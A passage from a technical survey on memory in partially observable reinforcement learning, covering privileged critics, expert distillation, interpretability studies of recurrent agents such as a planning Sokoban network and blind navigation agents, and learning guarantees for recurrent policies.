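Why the latent state helps is not obvious, since the expected gradient is the same without it. Baisero and Amato argue that V(h) is already exactly what the gradient requires. They conjecture that the latent state gives the critic a hint about the belief, which the critic would otherwise have to learn to extract from the history. If so, a random state drawn from the belief would help as much as the true one. Baisero proposes testing this in *Role of State in Partially Observable RL*, and describes the success of these methods as "still poorly understood". Baisero also hypothesizes that the latent state breaks a vicious cycle, in which a poor memory leads to a poor critic, a poor policy,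 and data from which the memory learns little.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a more precise reason by bounding the critic's error after a finite amount of training. An ordinary critic's bound contains a term for aliasing, which occurs when the agent's memory merges histories that lead to different beliefs. Suppose the memory in the two-state example holds only the latest reading. After an "A", the probability of state A given the memory alone is 0.85, but the true belief is 0.97 if the previous reading was also "A" and 0.5 if it was "B". The aliasing term is a discounted sum of such gaps over future steps. The term is zero for a critic that also sees the latent state, because the latent state and the memory together determine the probabilities of their own next values.

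This would help most early in training, when the memory is poor. But the proof assumes a fixed memory and linear function approximation, so it does not cover a recurrent network that is still learning what to remember. Another error term, which comes from estimating the policy gradient, can be larger with the privileged critic.

The critic doesn't need the whole latent state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that the gradient stays unbiased if the critic receives the history and any signal that depends on the latent state, such as an extra sensor's reading. They also propose two tests for choosing a signal. The first, which can run before training, removes whatever the history predicts from both the signal and the future reward, then checks whether the remainders are related. The second checks whether adding the signal makes a trained critic's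 predictions more accurate.

In a small artificial environment, reward depended almost entirely on two of five features, neither of which the agent could see. Over ten runs, the total return during training averaged about 106,000 with an ordinary critic, 119,000 when the critic saw all five features, and 123,000 when it saw all but an irrelevant one. The standard deviations were 16,000 to 18,000, so the difference between the last two could easily be chance. On standard benchmarks, critics given well-chosen partial information often did as well as or better than critics given the full state. In the card game Concentration, the critic with the full state had trouble learning, probably because most of what it saw was irrelevant.

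### Learning from an informed expert

Expert distillation uses privileged information more directly. Engineers first train an expert that sees the latent state, so its task is an ordinary MDP. They then train a student, which sees only observations, to choose the actions the expert would choose. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the student learns to copy recordings of the expert acting. In DAgger, the student acts and the expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken, so the student also learns to recover from its own mistakes. Both methods give the student a target action at every step, so it doesn't have to wait for a reward.

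Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that training with privileged information can be efficient under perfect decodability, where the full history determines the latent state. Their method learns an expert and, separately, a decoder that computes the current latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new observation. The trained agent uses the decoder to update its decoded state at each step, as a recurrent network updates its hidden state, and does what the expert would do in that state. The method needs a polynomial number of episodes and polynomial computing time. Without privileged information, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps it takes to identify the state.

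The combination lock satisfies the condition, because its starting state and transitions are deterministic. But the expert still has to find the combination. PPO would fail to do that even if it could see the state, and a privileged critic would not help.

Under standard hardness assumptions, Cai and colleagues prove that the plain form of the asymmetric actor-critic method, with tables in place of networks, needs more than polynomially many episodes on some POMDPs that satisfy the observability condition. The method does little computation per episode, so if polynomially many episodes were enough, it would also run in polynomial time. Golowich and colleagues' lower bound rules out such a fast algorithm.

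Cai and colleagues' improved version uses the latent states to learn an approximate belief for every short window of history. It then updates the policy for all these windows, including ones the agent has not encountered. This needs only polynomially many episodes, but the computation remains quasipolynomial.

Privileged information cannot make every POMDP tractable. A planner with a complete model can simulate the environment and look at the latent states, so it could run any of these training methods itself. If one of them worked efficiently on all POMDPs, planning would be easy too, which would contradict the PSPACE result.

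### When the expert never needs to look

Distillation fails badly when acting well requires looking for information. In the two-state example, the expert sees the latent state, so it commits correctly at every step and gets a reward of 10. It never takes a reading, because a reading would reduce its reward by 1 and add no information. The student learns to skip readings too, so its belief stays at 0.5. At that belief, the expert chose A half the time and B the other half, so the student picks one at random. It averages −45 per step, compared with about 1.1 for the best policy without access to the state.

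More data does not fix this, because the student is already matching the expert as closely as it can. Adding readings to the training data doesn't help much either. After one "A" reading, the expert picks A in 85% of cases and B in 15%. A student that reproduces these proportions averages −6.5 when it picks A and −83.5 when it picks B, or about −18 overall. The student should take another reading, but the expert never demonstrates this.

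Cai and colleagues prove that distillation can fall short even when the task doesn't require gathering information. In a one-step problem with two states and rewards between 0 and 1, a student with unlimited data can score almost (1 − γ)/4 below the best policy, where γ measures observability. With γ = 0.7, the gap is about 0.075.

The same failure occurs in models that process images and text. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher was given a crop of the relevant part of an image, while the student got the whole image and could call a tool for a closer view. Training the student to imitate the teacher's answers made it use the tool less.

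*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that engineers often repair a distilled student with further reinforcement learning. That paper and *RAIL* (2026) both propose to prevent the problem by restricting the expert to information that the student can also recover. The student can then copy the expert's behaviour, but some of the advantage of the extra information is lost. In the two-state example, an expert without access to the latent state would face the same decision problem as the student.

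A privileged critic avoids the failure because the policy learns from the rewards of its own actions, including later rewards that a reading makes possible. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea outside simulation, where extra sensors can give the critic its information during training. The policy learns from recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic estimates are better than usual.

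### Imitation under noisier dynamics

Many robot tasks lie between these extremes, because the observations are informative but don't determine the latent state exactly. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study this case in *To Distill or Decide?* with a model called the perturbed block MDP. In this model, the observation identifies the latent state with probability 1 − δ and can be anything with probability δ.

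They first prove that a short window is enough to approximate the belief when δ is small. The expected gap between the true belief and one computed from the last L steps is at most 2√S(8δ)^(L/2), where S is the number of latent states. With 100 states and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.01 for a six-step window. Unlike most of the guarantees discussed so far, it is small enough to be useful, but it requires δ below 1/8 and so does not cover the 85% sensor. The result favours reinforcement learning with frame stacking, which needs no privileged information.

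Distillation also requires the student to infer the latent state well enough to predict the expert's action, so the student's belief must be concentrated on one state. If the transitions are deterministic, evidence accumulates and the belief soon concentrates. Song and colleagues prove that the student's loss is then at most a constant times δ, plus an error that shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

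Random transitions keep adding uncertainty to the belief about the latent state. In the extreme case, the environment draws a new latent state at every step, so old observations carry no information about the current state and a longer window doesn't help. The student then mistakes the state at a rate of up to δ per step, and its chance of departing from the expert's behaviour over H steps grows in proportion to δH until it levels off. The same environment is easy for reinforcement learning, because each step is a separate problem and the agent only has to learn the best action for each observation.

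Song and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, which the agent sees as images. They first checked whether perfect decodability holds by training networks on 2,000 recorded episodes per task to predict the latent state from the last one to five images. They scaled the errors so that always guessing the average would score roughly 1. Some joint angles were easy to predict, with an error of 0.006 for one elbow, but the error for one ankle's angular velocity was 0.82.

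The errors were largest at the start of episodes. This suggests real ambiguity, because the shortened history leaves out no images at that point. But the networks may have learned poorly, and they did not receive past actions, so Song and colleagues treat the test as only suggestive. The test still gives reason to doubt that Cai and colleagues' polynomial guarantee explains success on such tasks.

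With deterministic dynamics, DAgger got the best final results on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning from images. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on easier tasks such as the walker. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motor commands of the humanoid and the dog. Reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and at the higher levels it beat DAgger without access to the latent state. Adding more images to the window sometimes improved reinforcement learning but not DAgger. These results agree with the theory, although each comes from only five runs and the noise was artificial. The theory doesn't fully explain the results, because a rough measure of how much is lost by using a short window was highest for the dog, the task on which reinforcement learning came closest to the best result.

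They also found that the best expert to imitate is not always the one trained for the student's own task. When the motor noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, students did better with experts that had trained under more noise, especially on the humanoid. This is probably because training with more noise makes an expert act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states still chooses a suitable action. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no motor noise.

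### Agents that succeed without the extra information

Privileged information can't be the whole explanation, because many recurrent agents succeed without it. Ni and colleagues' agent learned only from observations, actions and rewards, and it beat specialised methods on most of the tasks tested. OpenAI Five's critic shared the policy's memory and had no separate input showing the hidden part of the map. In Baisero and Amato's experiments, the agent with an ordinary critic learned five of the eight tasks, and on three of them it matched the agent whose critic also saw the latent state. Ebi and colleagues found that an ordinary critic did best when the task was to repeat an episode's first observation.

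Some successes that used a privileged critic may also have needed little memory. Louette and colleagues point out that in drone racing, the next gate rarely leaves the camera's view. In such tasks, the agent may succeed as much because recent observations nearly determine the latent state as because the critic had extra information.

The clearest benefits appear where reward alone gives too little guidance. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) used privileged information in a third way, as something for the agent to predict. Their agent moved around a small grid, saw only the area in front of it, and received a reward only if it reached a goal it hadn't been told. During training, it also had to predict a short description of its position, goal, current subgoal, progress and inventory, most of which came from the simulator.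 The policy never received this description as input.

They compared this agent with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 tasks, 15 at each of four difficulty levels. On the easiest level, both agents did well. On the second, where the agent has to create the goal object before reaching or holding it, the agent with the prediction task did better on every task, and plain PPO failed completely on some. On the third level, both did poorly, but the agent with the prediction task still did considerably better on almost half of the tasks. On the hardest level, where the agent must also line up objects without any reward for doing so, both failed.

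## What has been found inside trained recurrent networks

Nasir and colleagues trained their agent to output a description of its position, goal and progress. Most recurrent agents have no such output, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to learn what the hidden state contains. Mutual information and the fit of a value gradient indicate what information a hidden state carries, but not whether the agent acts on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe what the agent does.

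### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k, where g is the vector of activations and wₖ is a vector of weights. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on recorded episodes, without changing the agent, and test the probe on new episodes.

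A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned. If the probed quantity is easy to compute from the current observation, the probe may have learned to compute it, so a good study also trains a probe on the raw observation. Kuo and colleagues found that random networks also preserve a lot of information, so probing an untrained network is another useful control.

Even a probe that passes both controls does not show that the agent uses the information. Suppose an agent in the two-state example stores the lead of "A" readings over "B" readings in each of two entries of its hidden state, but its policy depends only on entry 1. A probe trained on entry 2 would decode the lead perfectly, yet erasing entry 2 would not change any of the agent's actions.

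An intervention can distinguish the two entries. Raising entry 1 from 0 to 2 makes the agent commit at once, while raising entry 2 has no effect. Interventions also need controls, because any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. The usual control is a change of the same size in a random direction.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a study of a language model, points out that a successful intervention need not recreate an activation that the network uses naturally, because different changes to a network can produce the same behaviour. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which a model tracks a state that includes a hidden bit, which depends on the order of earlier moves. Researchers flip only that bit, then check whether the model updates the altered state correctly at the next move. A network that computes from the altered memory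 should keep following the rules of the task.

### A plan in the hidden state

The best-studied recurrent agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so Sokoban is an ordinary MDP and its best policy needs no memory. Studies of this agent show what a recurrent network can learn from reward alone, but not how a network fills in missing information.

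The agent's network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three LSTM layers. Each layer's hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network runs all three layers three times (three "ticks") before each move. It has no built-in model of the game and no planning module. But it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move, which made researchers suspect that it plans.

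Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the hidden state. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so it had 160 weights.

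For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, averaged over the classes. For each class, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Probes trained on the hidden state did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Also giving a probe the hidden state at the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores its expectations about a square at the matching position in its hidden state.

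When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some levels the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate.

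They compare this process to bidirectional search, in which a planner works from the start and the goal until the two searches meet. This can save a lot of work. With three options at every step, there are 59,049 ten-step routes from the start, but only 486 five-step routes from the two ends combined.

To test whether the agent follows the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

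| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors, used as a control, sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, probably because the levels have only two routes and anything that disrupts the short one favours the other. The rate varied widely between sets of random vectors, but the probes' vectors sent the agent the long way much more often in every layer. After an intervention, the plan that the probes decoded from the hidden state also changed to the long route, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan.

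This result complicates the view that the hidden state tracks a belief. In a fully visible game, the current board shows the latent state, so a memory that held only the belief would contain only the current board. The DRC's memory also contains a plan. Recurrence lets the network spread a long computation over many ticks and steps, which is useful even when the network has nothing to remember about the world. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a deep network without a recurrent memory, so recurrence is not the only way to provide enough computation.

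### Pausing to compute

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on much harder levels. Their interventions made the smallest change to the hidden state h that raised a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector, and ‖p‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The average column in the table below gives the share of interventions that changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The best-case column counts a success if the agent accepted at least one of the available alternatives without an obviously fatal move.

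| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's own direction predicted well, but changing what it read had little effect. Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent's route in more than 90% of cases, so the results seem to conflict, but the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues changed several squares at once, on simple levels with two routes, and repeated the change at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square that the agent or box was on, and suggest that the rest of the hidden state still contained the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually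 worked out a better plan and followed it.

The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The plan behind these predictions takes time to form, and the agent has learned to gain that time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most of the cycles began in the first five steps.

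Several experiments indicate that the agent gains computing time from these cycles. At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes where the agent was not cycling. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 otherwise, though part of that difference could be because worse plans have more room to improve. Replacing the cycles with waiting gave stronger evidence. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the agent then took exactly the same path as after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more these agents stood still instead of walking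 in circles.

Extra time helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. Waiting six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with this wait, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't wait.

### How the network extends a plan

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The three layers together have 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. In 20 channels, a high value at a square means that a box will leave it in a particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mostly hold the positions of objects, and 21 have no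 clear meaning.

To test these labels, they erased the values that a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute whatever the current board revealed. Erasing the path channels cut the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so group size does not explain the difference. The agent relies heavily on computation from earlier steps, even though it can always see the whole board.

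Directly changing the box channels made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movements, the rate was 53.2% with the channels, up from 20.7% with the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, like entry 2 in the two-state example. This explanation fits the agent probe better than the box probe, which was already almost as effective as the channels. The agent channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box.

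Some path channels store moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the direction for the later box while a short-term channel controls the earlier one. After the earlier box passes, the network copies the stored direction into the short-term channel.

The network extends its plan with kernels, which are small grids of weights that update each square from its neighbours. Suppose the "right" channel is active at the third square of a row. Pushing a box right from there would move it to the fourth square, and a kernel activates the channel at that square too. Repeated updates extend the path one square at a time until it meets an obstacle. Other kernels extend paths backward from targets, and weaker ones make paths turn corners. These kernels encode where each move leads, which is part of a transition model, although nobody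 trained the network to predict the next board.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend a path also carry these values back along it, erasing it square by square and leaving room for an alternative. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels on a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They also strengthened all the path-extending kernels by a factor of 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (counting the outer wall).

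Whether this process is search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value. With low confidence, it concluded that the DRC does not do this, because the researchers could not find a value for each plan in the hidden state. The later analysis shows that the network builds competing paths and removes those that fail. But the network does not seem to compare the paths' lengths. It usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

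Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Their analysis identifies the parts of the network that construct and choose plans, which is much stronger evidence in the dispute over learned optimisers than an agent's ability to adapt to new tasks. The evidence is still limited to one kind of network on one puzzle. The detailed account comes from a single trained network, but four others had similar kernels and the same competition between directions.

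### Maps in agents that cannot see

An agent that navigates without vision must remember what it has found out. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. Each agent knows its position and heading relative to where it started, but has no camera or touch sensor. It can detect a wall only by trying to move and registering a smaller change in position than expected.

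The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never visited, while agents without memory almost always failed. Its paths were 62.9% as efficient as the shortest possible ones, counting failures as zero. A simple rule of walking toward the goal and following any wall in the way was 46% efficient by the same measure, even when the researchers supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

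To find out how far back the agent's memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its hidden state at every step from only the most recent observations. Performance kept improving until they included about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The shorter histories might have hurt the agent only because it had always trained with full ones, so they also trained new agents with limited histories. Even with 256 steps, the longest history they could manage, the new agents did not match the original. The robots with hidden velocities, by contrast, need only a few recent observations.

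A linear probe predicted from the hidden state, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. The agent has therefore in effect learned a touch sensor, but detecting the latest collision takes little memory.

To test the longer-term contents of an agent's memory, researchers gave its final hidden state to a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent then made the trip from the beginning. Researchers had trained it on such trips so that it could learn to use whatever the memory contained. Its paths were 85.0% efficient. It cut out the first agent's detours, sometimes crossing areas that the first agent had not visited, and did equally well on the journey back.

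The rise from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates the benefit of the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory also did better than 62.9%. Measured against those agents, the benefit was 13 percentage points. Memories from an untrained network that had followed the same path were no better than empty ones. This is evidence against the view that random memory is nearly as good as learned memory, at least when an agent has to combine information from hundreds of steps.

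Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's hidden state. They scored each plan by dividing its overlap with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% using the trained agent's hidden state and 12.5% using an untrained network's. The plans are rough, and part of their accuracy comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

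The memory was selective. Another network, trained to recover the agent's earlier positions from it, made larger errors for detours than for the rest of the path. Lambrechts and colleagues similarly found that their networks discarded irrelevant variables. Forgetting detours also helps explain the second agent's shortcuts.

None of these tests changed the map in an agent's memory and checked whether the same agent then took a different route. The transplant shows that the hidden state contains useful spatial information, but a new agent had to learn to use it, and the original agent might use only part of it. Maps may also be less common in ordinary agents. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map-drawing test on agents with a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of maps. They suggest that the camera allows easier solutions.

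### Old observations that still matter

Another way to study memory is to measure how strongly each past observation affects the present decision. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, a paper on the pixel games from the frozen-memory experiments, do this with gradients. For a decision at step n, they calculate

z(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(zₙ, a) / ∂oₜ‖₁

where Q(zₙ, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward for action a. The gradient measures how much that estimate would change if one pixel of the old observation oₜ changed slightly, and the formula adds up these effects over all pixels and actions. Dividing z(t) by its total over all steps gives the share of influence that belongs to each observation. The same gradients, drawn as images, form saliency maps that show which parts of an old screen still matter.

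The most informative results come from the fully visible versions of the games, where the latest screen contains everything relevant, so the belief depends on that screen alone. The agents' value estimates still depended on observations from the whole episode, even in the simple task of balancing a pole. The architecture did not require this, because each network had a connection that bypassed the memory.

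An agent can be sensitive to an old observation without benefiting from it. In a linear memory, old inputs fade at a fixed rate, so traces of useless ones can remain for a long time. Later layers can learn to handle these traces during training because the traces vary little between episodes.

An unusual observation can therefore disrupt an agent long afterwards. Wang and colleagues recorded an episode, added random noise to one observation, left all later observations unchanged, and ran an agent with an LRU memory through the altered recording. In one example, the noise still changed the agent's preferred action 50 steps later. After 100 steps, it no longer changed the action but still distorted the value estimates. Wang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, but the result clearly differs from how a belief would behave in a fully visible game, where the next clean screen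 would remove the error completely.

*Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports a more recent causal test, in which researchers changed the memory itself. It studies teams of agents that each see only part of a game. Their network has built-in slots for concepts, and training determines what each slot represents. One slot came to track a particular enemy, while others tracked the agent's own condition and direction of movement. The team won every game without intervention, but switching off any one of four slots cut its win rate to between 0% and 10%, measured over ten games each. This shows that the policy depends on the slots, but not that each slot's meaning matches its label, since damage to almost any important part of a network could lose games. Making the agents behave as if the enemy were somewhere else would be a more specific test.

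### Controllers with three memory nodes

Researchers can also measure how much memory an agent's behaviour requires without examining the hidden state. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents with PPO and then built small finite-state controllers to imitate them. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the new observation determine the probabilities of each action and each next node. The counter from −2 to 2 in the two-state example is one such controller.

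They recorded each trained agent's observations and actions, then trained another network to predict the actions using only a few discrete memory nodes. The table shows results for controllers with three nodes and for a planner that had the complete model and 30 minutes to search. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Latent states | Recurrent agent | Three-node controller | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
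| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Network, larger version | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The three-node controllers can hold less than two bits of information about the past. Together with the current observation, this was enough to reproduce most of the agent's performance in these tasks, despite the huge number of latent states. This supports the view that many tasks need little memory.

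Hudák and colleagues treated each agent as a black box, so their result covers only what the agent does. Its hidden state could have held a detailed belief that the policy hardly used. The result also does not show that the task itself needs so little memory. On the rocks task, the planner did much better than the recurrent agent, so the controller reproduced a policy that was far from the best.

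Hudák and colleagues also trained agents for whole families of POMDPs, where the agent does not know which member of the family it faces. On some families, the controllers did much worse than the networks they copied, even with more than three nodes. In one such case, the researchers replaced the imitating network's discrete nodes with a continuous memory, and it then matched the original agent, so the discrete memory had caused the loss. This is what one would expect if the agent has to gather evidence about which POMDP it faces as well as about its situation within it.

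### What a general agent must know

Some evidence about what agents contain is mathematical. An earlier theorem shows that if an agent can achieve a very wide range of goals in a fully visible environment, an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent must therefore in some sense contain a model of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

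The proof infers transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′. They give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. If its first move is "left", at most k of the next n tries of action a in state s must lead to s′. If its first move is "right", more than k must do so. A good agent picks the option more likely to succeed, so its first move shows whether it expects more than k of the tries to lead to s′. With n = 100 and p = 0.3, an optimal agent switches from "right" to "left" when k rises from 29 to 30, which reveals that p is about 0.3.

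The agent does not have to be perfect. Suppose its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, with δ below ½. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 100 and 0.006 when n is 10,000.

The same bound holds under partial observability, even if every state produces the same observation, because these goals have no time limit. After its first move, the agent can act at random. Cifuentes assumes a finite environment in which every state can be reached from every other, so a random walk will eventually take action a in state s as often as the goal requires. The first move is therefore the only decision that affects the agent's chance of success, whatever it observes, and choosing that move requires knowing p.

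The result is limited because its goals refer to latent states, so the agent must interpret a request about s and s′ even if it can never tell when it is in either. Cifuentes points out that an agent may achieve such a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where every state looks the same could be optimal without having learned anything about the transitions. Cifuentes also says that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

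In practice, recurrent agents are usually far from meeting the theorem's conditions. OpenAI Five learned to win one game, and nobody could give it millions of goals about hidden parts of the map. Even if an agent met the conditions, the theorem would imply little about its hidden state. Transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next, so a network can store them in its weights, as the Sokoban agent does with the effects of its moves. The network could store these probabilities perfectly and still keep no record of where the agent is.

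## Whether learning guarantees reach the agents people use

A proof could show in advance whether training will work on the next task, while examining a trained network shows only what training produced. Since 2021, several groups have proved that particular reinforcement learning algorithms find good policies in POMDPs where the past soon stops mattering. None of the proofs below covers an LSTM or GRU trained with PPO, the kind of training used for OpenAI Five and many smaller agents. The proofs mostly address one of the four questions about a trained agent, whether gradient descent finds a good policy, and deal with representation and exploration largely by assumption.

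### A recurrent network that barely moves

The analysis by Cayci and Eryilmaz comes closest to a recurrent agent. Their memory has m entries, and each entry updates from its own previous value and the new input:

zₜ = φ(w zₜ₋₁ + u · xₜ)

Here w is a single number, u is a vector of weights, xₜ contains the observation and the action, and φ is a smooth function such as tanh. This is like the LRU with a non-linear function added. The output layer keeps its random initial values, so training adjusts only w and u.

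The algorithm trains a critic on whole episodes of T steps, then improves the policy with a natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the weights. Cayci and Eryilmaz prove that at least one policy it produces is within ε of the best, apart from some error terms. This takes on the order of 1/ε² policy updates and a memory with on the order of 1/ε⁴ entries. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires 100 updates and 10,000 entries, and ε = 0.01 requires 10,000 updates and 100 million entries.

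The proof needs this width to keep the network close to its random starting point. After each critic update, the algorithm pulls every weight back to within a distance proportional to 1/√m of its starting value. In a very wide network, each weight then hardly moves, so the output is almost a linear function of the weight changes, and training amounts to linear regression on a huge set of random features of the history. Theorists call this the near-initialisation regime. A network trained this way is more like the agents with frozen random memories than like Wijmans and colleagues' navigation agent, whose memory was far more useful than an untrained network's.

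The guarantee also depends on how long the memory must last. Let α be the largest size that any w can reach, and suppose φ never has a slope above 1. If α is 0.9, the constants in the proof stay bounded however long the episode is, but an input's effect on the memory falls to at most about 0.5% after 50 steps. If α is above 1, the required width and number of updates grow like αᵀ, which is the exploding gradient problem in another form. T cannot be small, because cutting episodes off at T steps adds an error of up to 2rγᵀ/(1 − γ)², where r is the maximum reward. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 1 only at 986 steps, and if α is 1.1, αᵀ is by then more than 10⁴⁰. Cayci and Eryilmaz leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

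They also assume that the agent can restart the environment at any time, so that every training episode is an independent sample. This is realistic in a simulator with short episodes, but not for a robot that nobody can reset, or for an agent like OpenAI Five that learns from consecutive pieces of hour-long games. Cayci and Eryilmaz explain that without restarts, a proof would have to track the latent state and the network's hidden state together, and that the usual tools are much harder to apply then because the hidden state can take a continuum of values.

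A more serious limitation concerns exploration. The bound on the policy's shortfall contains the square root of κ times an approximation error, where κ is the largest ratio between a history's probability under the best policy and its probability under a policy encountered during training. The environment contributes the same factors to both probabilities, so only the agent's choices affect the ratio. The untrained network gives all A actions equal probability, so if the best policy always picks a single action in each situation, κ is at least Aᵀ over T steps. With two actions and 30 steps, this is 1.07 billion, which is the number of combinations of the 30-step lock, but the same minimum applies to easy tasks of that size. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak unless the approximation error is far below 1/κ.

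### Windows in place of a hidden state

The other line of proofs covers agents without recurrence, which read only their last ℓ actions and observations. It builds on Kara and Yüksel's table-based Q-learning, whose convergence result holds only in the limit and so does not show how much experience the agent needs.

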